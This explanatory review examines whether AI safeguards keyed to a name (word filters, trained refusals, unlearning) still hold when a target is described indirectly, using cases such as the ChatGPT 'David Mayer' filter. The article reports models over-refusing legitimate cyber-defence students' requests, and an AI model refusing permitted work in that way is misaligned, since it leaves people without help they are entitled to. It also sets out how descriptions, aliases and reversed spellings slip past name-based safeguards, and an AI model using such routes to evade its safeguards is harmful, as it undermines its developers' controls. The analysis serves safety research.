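# Do AI safeguards tied to a name still work when the target is only described?

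## Names, descriptions and three kinds of safeguard

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue text and answer questions. Its developers sometimes need to stop it from producing content about a particular target, which may be a person, a fictional character, a pathogen, a weapon or a single fact. Any measure that does this is a safeguard. Many safeguards use the target's name at some point, whether in a list of banned words, in the training examples or in the questions engineers use to test the result. But people can refer to a target without naming it, so researchers in privacy, copyright and weapons safety have had to ask whether a safeguard set up with a name still works when the name is missing.

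Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, illustrate the problem with a harmless case in which someone has made a model forget the novelist Stephen King. The model says it does not know who wrote *The Shining*, but answers "Stephen King" when a user asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining*, so both questions are about the same book, but the second describes it instead of naming it.

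### Ways to pick out a target

"Stephen King" is a name. An alias is another name for the same target, such as the fuller "Stephen Edwin King" or the pen name Richard Bachman. A description identifies the target by something true of it, and works only if it fits one thing: "the author of *The Shining*" fits only King, while "an American horror writer" fits many people. A chain of facts is a description with another description inside it, such as "the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance". Aliases, descriptions and chains are all indirect references. These categories can overlap. For example, "the King of Horror" has the form of a description, but people use it as a nickname.

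The Jack Torrance question is a multi-hop question, one that needs two or more linked facts to answer. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and define a chain as a series of triples in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. In King's case the triples are:

- (Jack Torrance, protagonist of, *The Shining*)
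- (*The Shining*, written by, Stephen King)

*The Shining* links the two facts, and the question does not mention it. Researchers call an unnamed link of this kind a bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) puts the same idea in the notation of functions. Each relation takes one entity and returns another, so a question with k hops applies k functions in turn and passes through k − 1 bridge entities. With two hops:

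written-by(protagonist-of(Jack Torrance)) = Stephen King

Shah and colleagues also give a three-hop version that starts from the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel and has two bridges, Torrance and the novel.

The target can be the bridge. Answering "What is the birthplace of the author of *The Shining*?" means going from the novel to Stephen King, the bridge, and then to Portland, Maine. Choi and colleagues use a question of this form about the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive, where the bridge is Elon Musk. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) calls the phrase that stands in for the bridge a "descriptive mention". Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues use "the singer of 'Superstition'" for Stevie Wonder in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), which tests latent reasoning, the linking of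 facts inside a model without written steps.

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write test questions of this sort with the bridge entity masked. For example, a question asking on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship could not mention France. Another model then judged whether each question had a single clear answer, and the researchers discarded those that did not.

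### Refusals, content filters and unlearning

In a refusal, the model itself declines a request because it was trained to. Training stores this behaviour in the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and it takes effect while the model processes the request and composes a reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains it. Each training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with a written specification of what a safe output is. The trainers attach the specification to the request, have a model reason over it and answer, and discard the answers that a judging model marks as unsafe. They then train on the remaining answers without the specification, so the model has to apply it from memory.

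A further stage rewards good answers. In OpenAI's older scheme the reward depended on whether the model had rightly complied or declined, given the request. That proved brittle where a request did not show its purpose, and for GPT-5 the company moved to a reward based on the output:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1, so an unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. A specification for a whole category need not contain any names, but the example requests introduce them. If nearly all the examples about a target contain its name, it is unclear whether the model has learned to refuse requests that use the name or all requests about the target.

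Models also decline to answer when they lack knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates these refusals from safety refusals, and points out that ordinary models learn the two in different training stages and from different data. The two can be hard to tell apart from a model's replies alone. A model that replies "I do not know" may have lost the fact about King, or it may still have the fact and have learned to give that reply.

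A content filter is a separate check that doesn't change the model's weights. It runs on the request before the model receives it, on the output before the user sees it, or on both. The simplest filter is a list. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a filter that blocks exact matches for listed words and phrases. The list can hold up to 10,000 custom entries of up to three words each. Microsoft offers a similar list that also accepts patterns, and its customers can apply a list to requests or to the model's replies. To block a name such as "Stephen King", someone types it into the list.

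Other filters work from meaning. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* describes one that takes a written definition of a topic, up to 200 characters, and evaluates text against it in context. Such a filter seems better suited to descriptions, but AWS tells customers not to use it to catch a person's name and directs them to the word list or to its filter for personal information. A customer who wants to block mentions of one novelist will therefore probably use exact matching. The most elaborate filters are classifiers, models trained to label a request or an output as allowed or not allowed. They learn from labelled examples, and a name becomes a trigger for them in much the same way as it does for a refusal.

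Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain facts. Choi and colleagues divide the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and the unlearned model should behave as though it had trained only on the retain set. Retraining from scratch would achieve this exactly, but it is too expensive for a large model, so researchers adjust the finished weights instead. The most direct method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on text about the target to make that text less probable. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) explain in *Who's Harry Potter?* that this method is imprecise. For example, if a passage has Harry introduce himself, penalizing the word "Harry" damages the model's command of the phrase "my name is" and does little to its knowledge of the novels.

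Eldan and Russinovich's own method relied on names. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the Harry Potter books, each with a generic substitute, so that Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Harry became Jon. They ran the model on the rewritten text, recorded its prediction at each point, and used those predictions to train it to continue the original text generically. They said their aim was to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, not to remove the name itself. Renaming Harry inside the model would have left the same knowledge in place under a new name.

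*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on 200 famous people, with Stephen King as its running example. The unlearning method receives only the target's name, usually with a short description to avoid confusion, and the original model. The model then generates texts about King, which serve as the forget set. One variant trains the model on questions that name King, paired with replies such as "I'm not sure." Researchers classify this as unlearning, but it is arguably a trained refusal, and the facts about King may still be in the weights.

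The label also covers a method that leaves the weights untouched and works by instruction alone, one of the twelve that Shah and colleagues compare. *Cortex* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind, which tells the model that it has no knowledge of the people on a list, with Stephen King at the top. The list of names alone evidently did not seem enough, so a separate clause covers indirect references and tells the model to leave these people out of any broader answer that would naturally mention them.

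### Transfer and forget quality

Transfer is the degree to which a safeguard set up with a name also works for indirect references. To measure it, a researcher has to keep the fact fixed and change only how its subject is referred to. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) does this for models that take pictures as well as text. It uses two questions with the same answer for each fact, one that names the subject and one that shows an image of it. For text, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) use only direct questions for the unlearning in *GONE* and keep paraphrases, reversed questions and multi-hop questions for the test. They include only questions that the model could answer before the unlearning, so a correct answer in the test counts as knowledge that the unlearning left behind.

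Qian and colleagues express the result as forget quality, the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removes:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

In an invented example, a model correctly answers 90% of both direct and indirect questions about King before unlearning. Afterwards it correctly answers 18% of the direct questions and 36% of the indirect ones. Forget quality is 1 − 18/90, or 80%, on direct questions and 1 − 36/90, or 60%, on indirect ones, so the safeguard transfers only partly to indirect questions.

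Qian and colleagues prefer a ratio because a model's starting accuracy differs from one set of questions to another. Suppose the same model had started at only 45% accuracy on the indirect questions and finished at 18%. Its final accuracy would be the same on both kinds of question, which looks like perfect transfer, but forget quality on the indirect ones would still be 60%. A score of zero means that unlearning did not change accuracy, and a negative score means that accuracy rose.

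The measure leaves out retention, or how well the model still answers questions it was not meant to forget. A model that could no longer answer anything after unlearning would score 100% on both direct and indirect questions. Shah and colleagues therefore check that the model can still answer who wrote *1984*. Jin and colleagues use a finer-grained test, in which the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still answer correctly who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

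In TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, forget quality has a second meaning, a statistical comparison between the unlearned model and one that never trained on the facts. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports TOFU scores of −5.03 and −31.05 for the same model, depending on which reference answers the researchers used. Neither score is a percentage. Refusals and content filters have no lost accuracy to measure, so the natural comparison is between the share of requests blocked with the name and the share blocked without it.

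### The name in the request, in the answer, or in neither

Studies disagree on what makes a question direct. Shah and colleagues count "Who wrote *The Shining*?" as a direct, one-hop question because a single fact connects the book to its author, even though King's name appears only in the answer. Choi and colleagues treat "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" the same way, and there too the name appears only in the answer.

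Most of the ordinary questions used by Jin and colleagues name the target. They classify a question whose answer is the target as a "reverse query", one of nine types of adversarial attack, and a question that uses an alias falls under another type. Qian and colleagues instead treat an alias as a form of reasoning, in which the model has to infer that if Bachman is King, whatever is true of King is also true of Bachman.

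| Question | Answer | Where King's name stands |
|---|---|---|
| What pseudonym has Stephen King published under? | Richard Bachman | In the request |
| Who wrote *The Shining*? | Stephen King | In the answer |
| Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance? | Stephen King | In the answer |
| What is the birthplace of the author of *The Shining*? | Portland, Maine | In neither |

Whether a word list works depends almost entirely on where the name appears. A list that contains only "Stephen King" and checks requests will stop the question about his pseudonym and none of the others. If it checks outputs, it will stop both questions to which King is the answer. It will miss the birthplace question unless the reply includes the author's name.

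The effect is less obvious in unlearning. Training a model not to say what King wrote may not stop it from saying who wrote *The Shining*, and Dahal and colleagues sensibly score reversed questions as a separate class. A study's single figure for "direct" questions may describe either direction, so a reader can't compare it with another study's figure without checking whether the name was in the question or the answer.

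There are three main views of what happens to a safeguard when the name is missing. The first is that safeguards depend on the wording, so protection built around "Stephen King" weakens as a request moves away from those words. The second is that they depend on the entity the model recognises, so any phrase that leads the model to King will trigger the safeguard as his name would. The third is that a model can rebuild a blocked target, because it may still work out a removed fact from the facts that remain.

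## The view that safeguards follow the wording

Developers can only tell a system what to block by giving it text, and most of that text uses the target's usual name. This is true of block lists, most examples that teach a model to refuse, and unlearning methods that start from a name. According to this view, the system therefore checks for the name or learns to react to it.

A block list follows the wording by construction. Whether a trained refusal does too depends on which rule the model learns. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 1,000 requests about Stephen King, all containing his name, and to answer many requests about other writers. The model could learn to refuse any request containing the words "Stephen King", or any request about the man. Both rules give the right response to every example, so the training doesn't favor the second. The first is arguably simpler because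 it doesn't require working out whom a description fits.

The two rules differ only in cases that the examples leave out. A model that follows the words will miss descriptions of King that don't name him. It will also raise false alarms, for example when the request concerns a different Stephen King.

Developers may have little besides wording on which to base a safeguard. In November 2024 OpenAI answered a complainant who wanted to see all the personal data it had used in training. The company replied that it does not link its training data to particular identities and has no index for finding a person in it, according to the *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission. It could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but that would not find every passage about the person. A company that can find people only by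 exact strings has an obvious reason to build safeguards that also match exact strings.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". When asked about him, it would start to answer, then delete its text and show an error message (*The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'*, The Wall Street Journal, 2024). 404 Media reported in *Not Just 'David Mayer'* that the names of two law professors caused the same error, and that typing any of the three names anywhere in a conversation ended it. Users soon listed six such names.

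| Name | Apparent target | Known complaint or request |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor at George Washington University | Complained publicly in 2023 but did not sue |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data-protection lawyer | Wrote about using EU law to have his data deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Law professor at Harvard | None known |
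| David Faber | Television anchor at CNBC | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear | None known |

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user receives it. The names caused no errors when developers used OpenAI's models outside ChatGPT, which supports this explanation because a change to the models' weights would probably have caused errors there too.

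The origin of the block is clearest in Hood's case. ChatGPT had claimed that he was among those found guilty in a bribery case at Note Printing Australia, a banknote printer. His lawyers said that he had reported the bribes and never faced charges, according to Fortune (2023). Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and that Ars Technica's own journalists ran into the block on his name in mid-2023. A reader of the technology blog Techdirt had noticed it about a month after Hood threatened to sue. Given the timing, the complaint likely led to the block, although OpenAI has not said so. The block stopped true statements about Hood as well as the false ones that OpenAI had agreed to filter.

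The explanation for the other names is mostly inference. Ars Technica reasoned from Hood's case that they were on the list because of complaints about invented facts. That fits Turley, because ChatGPT had generated a claim that he committed sexual harassment on a trip that never took place. It may fit Scorza, if a deletion request counts as a complaint. It does not fit Zittrain, who had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Suing OpenAI did not always lead to a block. Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued the company for defamation, and ChatGPT answered normally.

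Techdirt accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. The reporter, Benj Edwards, replied under the article that the filter was known to date from the settlement with Hood, and that OpenAI had never disputed this. Edwards's own article had been more cautious, saying only that the first name filter "possibly" dated from the settlement. The cautious wording seems about right, because OpenAI's failure to dispute the date doesn't confirm it.

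The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that by Tuesday, December 3, ChatGPT could say "David Mayer" again, but the other five names still produced errors. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". In the second statement, OpenAI confirmed that it had a tool for flagging names but did not explain why the other five were on the list.

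### Shared names and roundabout requests

A filter that matches an exact name cannot distinguish between people who share it. "David Mayer" is common enough that observers never established which one the filter was for, if it was for anyone. One candidate was a theatre historian who died in 2023, whom officials had earlier confused with a Chechen militant using the name as an alias. Another was David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family. The Wall Street Journal thought this unlikely because ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild". This is weak evidence, because a filter for the exact words "David Mayer" would have allowed "David de Rothschild" whoever it was meant to protect. De Rothschild's own statement that he had made no request is stronger evidence.

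The filter affected everyone called David Mayer, whoever its target was. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list with a David Mayer on it. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that ChatGPT would not acknowledge the name even for a user who had entered it as their own. Once OpenAI had lifted the block, ChatGPT told Entrepreneur that the name could refer to several people and asked which one the magazine meant, so the model could evidently take account of an ambiguity that the filter could not.

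The filter also stopped some requests that did not contain a listed name. 404 Media reported that convoluted attempts to get ChatGPT to say "David Mayer" failed, including one that gave the name spelled backwards. A check on requests alone would have missed the reversed name, but a check on the output would catch the name in the reply however the user asked for it.

This transfer is limited because the filter does not identify whom a request is about and misses any reply that omits the name. A researcher who described people to ChatGPT and asked only for their names might therefore have concluded that the filter recognised them, when it was only matching words. So a block on an indirect request doesn't refute the wording view unless the researcher knows where the check is applied.

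### What happened to the filters, and to the data

It is unclear whether the name filters still exist in 2026. The latest dated test appears to be from April 2025, when the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT who Jonathan Turley was and repeatedly received the old error message. In *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, the cartoonist Ted Rall made a similar claim about his own name, but he relied on an anonymous colleague's conversation with the chatbot.

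People can still ask to be kept out of ChatGPT's answers through a process described on OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Applicants give the personal details that appear in replies, such as a name or phone number, and link to chats that contain them. OpenAI then weighs privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. OpenAI does not disclose there whether a successful request leads to a block on the name or to something more selective. Moon (2026), in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, describes newer refusals that concern particular people. These apply to imitating an author's writing, which is a much narrower restriction than a ban on the name, so they do not settle the question.

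Privacy campaigners object that a block of this kind leaves the data in place. The Austrian organisation noyb filed a complaint in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it could not. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said it could block data for certain prompts, such as those containing the complainant's name, but only by blocking everything about him. This would explain why a dispute over one false statement could lead to a block on a name.

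The organisation made the objection more directly in a second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025 for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had said he was convicted of murdering two of his children, and had mixed true details such as his home town into the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers the data a company holds internally as well as the data it shows users, so hiding a false statement does not meet the duty to be accurate. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story by then because it had begun to search the web for information about people. But noyb pointed out that the false data might still be inside the system, and asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

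No regulator appears to have ruled on the argument. In late 2025, noyb's log of the first complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, listed the case as pending, and noyb listed the second as pending too, with the Irish regulator in charge. Whatever the legal answer, the technical point seems sound, since a content filter doesn't change the model's weights.

### Attack vocabulary in a defence exercise

A name filter follows wording by design. Whether a trained refusal does too has to be tested, and one kind of evidence is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) looked for over-refusal in 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each conversation consisted of one student request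 for help and one reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, all models from 2024.

The models refused 291 of the requests (12.2%). Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. These figures include partial refusals, such as vague advice without usable detail. They are probably too high, because a program identified refusals by their typical phrases, and in a check of 200 replies it marked 50% as refusals while human readers marked 35%.

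The researchers then divided the requests by whether they contained any of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the requests with a listed word and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72.

Every request came from a defender in the same authorised contest, so the comparison holds the setting and purpose constant, but not the task. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups "semantically equivalent", but they formed them with the word list and describe no step that matched requests by content. Refusal rates varied greatly by task, from 43.8% for hardening systems and 34.3% for analysing malware to zero for analysing logs. A student who writes "exploit" is probably asking for something different from a student who is reading a log, and the word "exploit" also helped determine a request's task category. Some of the gap between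 30.5% and 11.2% may therefore come from what the students wanted rather than how they worded it.

A cleaner test would change the words and keep the task. The researchers reworded some requests without changing their technical content, and refusals of those requests fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is good evidence that wording affects refusals, but they kept the attack vocabulary, so the result does not show how much of the larger gap is due to those eleven words.

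The percentages also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a listed word, and that those requests account for about 37 of the 291 refusals. Other words may have triggered the remaining 250 or so, because the list was short and did not include "malware" or "ransomware".

Campbell and colleagues themselves doubt that the models were matching keywords. They tried to predict refusals from different features of the requests and scored each attempt by the chance that it ranked a refused request above an answered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attack words and users' claims of authorisation together scored 0.572. Embeddings, which represent similar texts as similar lists of numbers, scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that the models respond to how close a request's meaning is to harmful content.

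That conclusion is plausible, but the scores do not establish it. A word found in about 5% of requests cannot help rank the other 95%, so its score would be low even if it had a strong effect wherever it appeared. Embeddings reflect a text's vocabulary and topic as well as its meaning, so a high score does not show which of these the models were using.

### What over-refusal can show

False alarms are what the wording view would lead one to expect, and both the name filter and the cyber-defence study provide them. But they test only half of the view. There are four combinations of word and target:

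| | The usual word is present | The usual word is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The request is about the target | The safeguard should work on any view | Transfer: the safeguard fails if it follows only the words |
| The request is not about the target | Over-refusal: the safeguard reacts if it follows the words | The safeguard should not react |

Over-refusal belongs in the lower left. It shows that a word can set off a safeguard, or at least make a refusal more likely, but not that the word is necessary for a refusal. A model could refuse a harmless request because it contains "exploit" and also refuse a harmful one that avoids the word.

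Some evidence fits more than one view because the wording and the target change together. An Associated Press story carried by WCBI, *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), reports that Anthropic's chatbot Claude would write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Claude may have been reacting to the names or to the people. To tell which, a researcher would have to request the same pamphlet about the same leader twice, once using the name and once using only a description.

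The views differ on the upper right of the table, where there is little evidence so far. The roundabout requests for "David Mayer" belong there, but they tested a filter, not a trained refusal. The cyber-defence conversations cannot supply the missing evidence, because all of them were legitimate and none should have been refused.

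## The view that safeguards follow the entity the model recognises

According to this view, a safeguard can cover descriptions of a person even if every training example uses the person's name. Before a model writes a reply, it converts the request into lists of numbers, and the numbers for "the author of *The Shining*" may end up close to those for "Stephen King". If training has linked a refusal to the numbers for the name, the description will trigger it as well.

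The argument depends on three claims. The first is that a capable model represents a target in much the same way however a request refers to it. The second is that refusal is an internal state that this representation can trigger. The third is that training on named examples attaches refusal to the target itself, not just to its name. The evidence for the first two claims is fairly good, at least for well-known targets, but there is little direct evidence for the third.

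### Representing something the request does not name

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or word fragment. Researchers search hidden states for features, which are patterns that become active when the text concerns a particular concept. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin and the element lithium.

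A feature for Franklin might detect only her name, but the entity view depends on features that also respond when the name is missing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found some in a medical example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They told Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. When they asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, the model suggested visual disturbances.

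These signs point to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The request did not contain the word, yet features that respond most strongly to "preeclampsia" were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. So the description activated the same features as the name would, and those features helped produce the answer.

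Preeclampsia is a favourable case because medical texts repeatedly list its signs next to its name. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the requests they try, and that their published examples are successes. The example shows that a model can do this, but not how often it does.

### Refusal as an internal state

The best evidence that refusals can depend on recognition comes from questions that a model declines for lack of knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found one internal direction that was active almost only on known entities of all four kinds, and another for unknown ones. A direction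 is a pattern of change in the hidden state that researchers can add or remove to test its effect.

Adding the "unknown" direction to the smaller Gemma model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, far more than before. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. The researchers had found the direction in the base model, before its training as a chatbot, and it still controlled refusals in the chatbot. This suggests that the later training attached refusals to an existing form of recognition, much as safety training would under the entity view.

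Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name is unfamiliar, but answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers boosted the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a sport at random.

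The same mechanism seems to explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave one he did not write. Its known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy was apparently enough to prevent a refusal, even though the model lacked the correct answer.

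Neither study shows that a description would work like a name. Ferrando and colleagues measured activations at the last word fragment of each name, and one of their examples suggests that spelling matters. "Michael Joordan", which most readers would see as a typing error, activated the direction for unknown entities. The mechanism in Claude is also incomplete. Boosting the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to make very strong changes to get interesting effects.

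In these cases recognition prevents a refusal, whereas a safeguard needs recognition to cause one. Lindsey and colleagues describe a possible way for this to happen. In Claude, features for particular dangers activate general features for harmful requests, which trigger refusals. They suggest that the model learns about particular dangers from ordinary text and that safety training then connects them to refusal. If so, any wording that activates the feature for a danger should lead to a refusal, even if it didn't appear in the safety training.

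Their example is an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will write one for either product alone but refuses to write one for using both together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. The request doesn't mention the gas, so the refusal seems to require a small inference. The example is weaker evidence than the medical case, though, because warnings often mention bleach and ammonia together, so the model may have learned to react to the pair of words.

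Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that, in 13 open chat models, a single direction controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. The September 2026 study *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* examines whether refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share such a direction.

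The researchers built 213 sets of four requests with the same topic and nearly the same wording. In each set, a model should decline one request because its subject does not exist or lacks reliable information, and another because its subject is real but sensitive. It should answer the other two, which are harmless versions. Requests built from one template, for example, ask how to find a phone number and differ only in the person or organisation.

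They ran the requests through Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and through a version of each that they had trained on both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they subtracted the average hidden state for the answered requests from the average for the declined ones, which gave one direction for declining from ignorance and another for declining on safety grounds. The cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

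The researchers also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction, which sounds like a stronger result but follows from the first. They defined the common direction as the one midway between the other two. If the cosine between those two is c, the component along the midway direction is

√((1 + c) ÷ 2)

This would be 0.71 even for two unrelated directions, so the cosine is the more informative figure.

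The overlap was also lopsided. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical test on hidden states, to separate safety refusals from their harmless counterparts, and it classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge requests correctly. A probe trained on the knowledge requests classified only 58% to 63% of the safety requests correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Two newer models showed the same pattern. The two kinds of refusal differed most in the final layers, where the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers conclude that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

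This supports the claim that refusal is an internal state that different triggers can produce. Adding either direction to harmless requests also generally made the models refuse more often, although the effect was much smaller in Gemma than in Llama. But the study does not test transfer, because the requests in each set differ in subject, not in how they refer to it. The researchers also kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the results cannot show how often refusals fail.

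### What the view predicts

If refusals follow the entity, transfer should depend on how easily a model can identify the target from the description. It should be strong for famous targets and familiar descriptions, such as "the author of *The Shining*", and weak for obscure people or little-known facts about famous ones. The wording view doesn't predict this pattern, because familiar and obscure descriptions both omit the name.

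The order in which a model learned a fact may also matter. A model trained on "A is B" often does not learn "B is A", a finding that researchers named the "reversal curse" in 2023. A model that has only read sentences like "Stephen King wrote this story" might therefore answer questions about King but fail to identify him from the story. This is unlikely to be a problem for *The Shining*, because people have written about the book and its author in both orders. For a minor story or a private person, the training text may only go from the name to the description. The model would then not recognise the entity when it is only described, and so would not refuse.

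Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) partly test this view with aliases in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, first using the title of the subject's Wikipedia article and then using other names that redirect to it. The question and the correct answer stayed the same. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, his pseudonym. Small spelling differences mattered least, and aliases and abbreviations mattered more. In a preliminary test on Pythia-12B, results were inconsistent for 23.7% of the pairs. Some models also answered incorrectly with the usual name but correctly with the alias.

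For the models with public training data, the researchers counted how often each name and each entity appeared in it. Accuracy rose with the entity's total frequency under all its names, not only with the frequency of the name in the question. If a model stored its facts separately for each name, only the name's frequency should matter. In Pythia-12B, the correlation with accuracy was 0.142 for the entity's frequency after controlling for the name's, and 0.074 for the name's frequency after controlling for the entity's. Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that a model shares some knowledge between names, and shares more for entities that appear often in its training data. This fits the prediction about fame, although the experiment measured recall, not refusals, and used no descriptions.

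The evidence for the prediction that stronger models should do better is mixed. Nishida and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent in several of the families they tested, but not in all cases. Their results for alternative names in the OLMo 2 family went against the prediction. Accuracy in the smallest model depended more on the entity's total frequency than on the alias's own (0.125 against 0.084), while in the largest it depended more on the alias's frequency (0.114 against 0.065). The larger model may already know most of the common names, which would leave rare aliases as its main source of error.

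The entity view also predicts that safeguards will carry over to descriptions better in models that reason in writing before they answer, because these models have more room to work out whom a description fits. But the wording view could explain the same result. A model that writes "this is Stephen King" in its reasoning has added the name to its own text, which could trigger a refusal that depends only on the name. To separate the two views, researchers would need to test models that answer without written reasoning.

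Defenders of the entity view can also argue that the failures it predicts do little harm. If a model cannot identify the person described, it has no stored facts about that person to reveal. This argument is good when applied to questions like King's birthplace. It is weaker when the request supplies the details that matter, such as a full description of a fictional character's appearance. It also fails if the model identifies the target only partway through a reply, after it has begun to comply.

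### The missing test of refusals

To settle the question, researchers would train a model to refuse requests that name certain people, then ask it about the same people using only descriptions. They would first have to check that the model can identify each person from the description. Otherwise, if it answered, they could not tell whether the refusal had failed to carry over or the model had not recognised the person. They would also need comparable descriptions of people the model should still discuss, in case the training had made it refuse descriptions in general. No published study appears to have done all this.

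Ordinary refusals are a poor substitute because the people mentioned and the kinds of request vary together. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) found that mentions of controversial figures predicted refusals by ChatGPT, but the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT was avoiding those people or whether they attract requests it would refuse anyway.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran about half of the experiment in *Learning to Refuse*. They started with 466 people whom Llama 3 8B knew well and trained it to refuse questions about a tenth of them, with replies such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about" followed by the name. They trained on half of the questions about each person and tested on the other half. In the version with the best overall score, forget quality on the new questions was 94%, so the refusals extended beyond the questions they trained on. But the model kept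 only 68% of its original accuracy on the other people.

The result fits both views, because Liu and colleagues report no test in which a description replaced the name. Their method may even encourage a model to rely on the name. They created more examples by taking questions about other people and substituting the name of someone the model should refuse to discuss. "What is Robert Burns's nationality?" became the same question about the comedian Darrell Hammond, with a refusal as the answer. Because the two questions differ only in the name, the name is the easiest thing for the model to learn from.

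The closest thing to a test of indirect references is the refusal-trained variant in the benchmark by Jin and colleagues. They trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions about one famous person at a time. Its average score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on ordinary questions (an 82% drop) and from 77.7 to 22.8 on adversarial ones (a 71% drop). The adversarial questions included aliases and reversed questions, so the small gap between the two drops seems to lend some support to the entity view.

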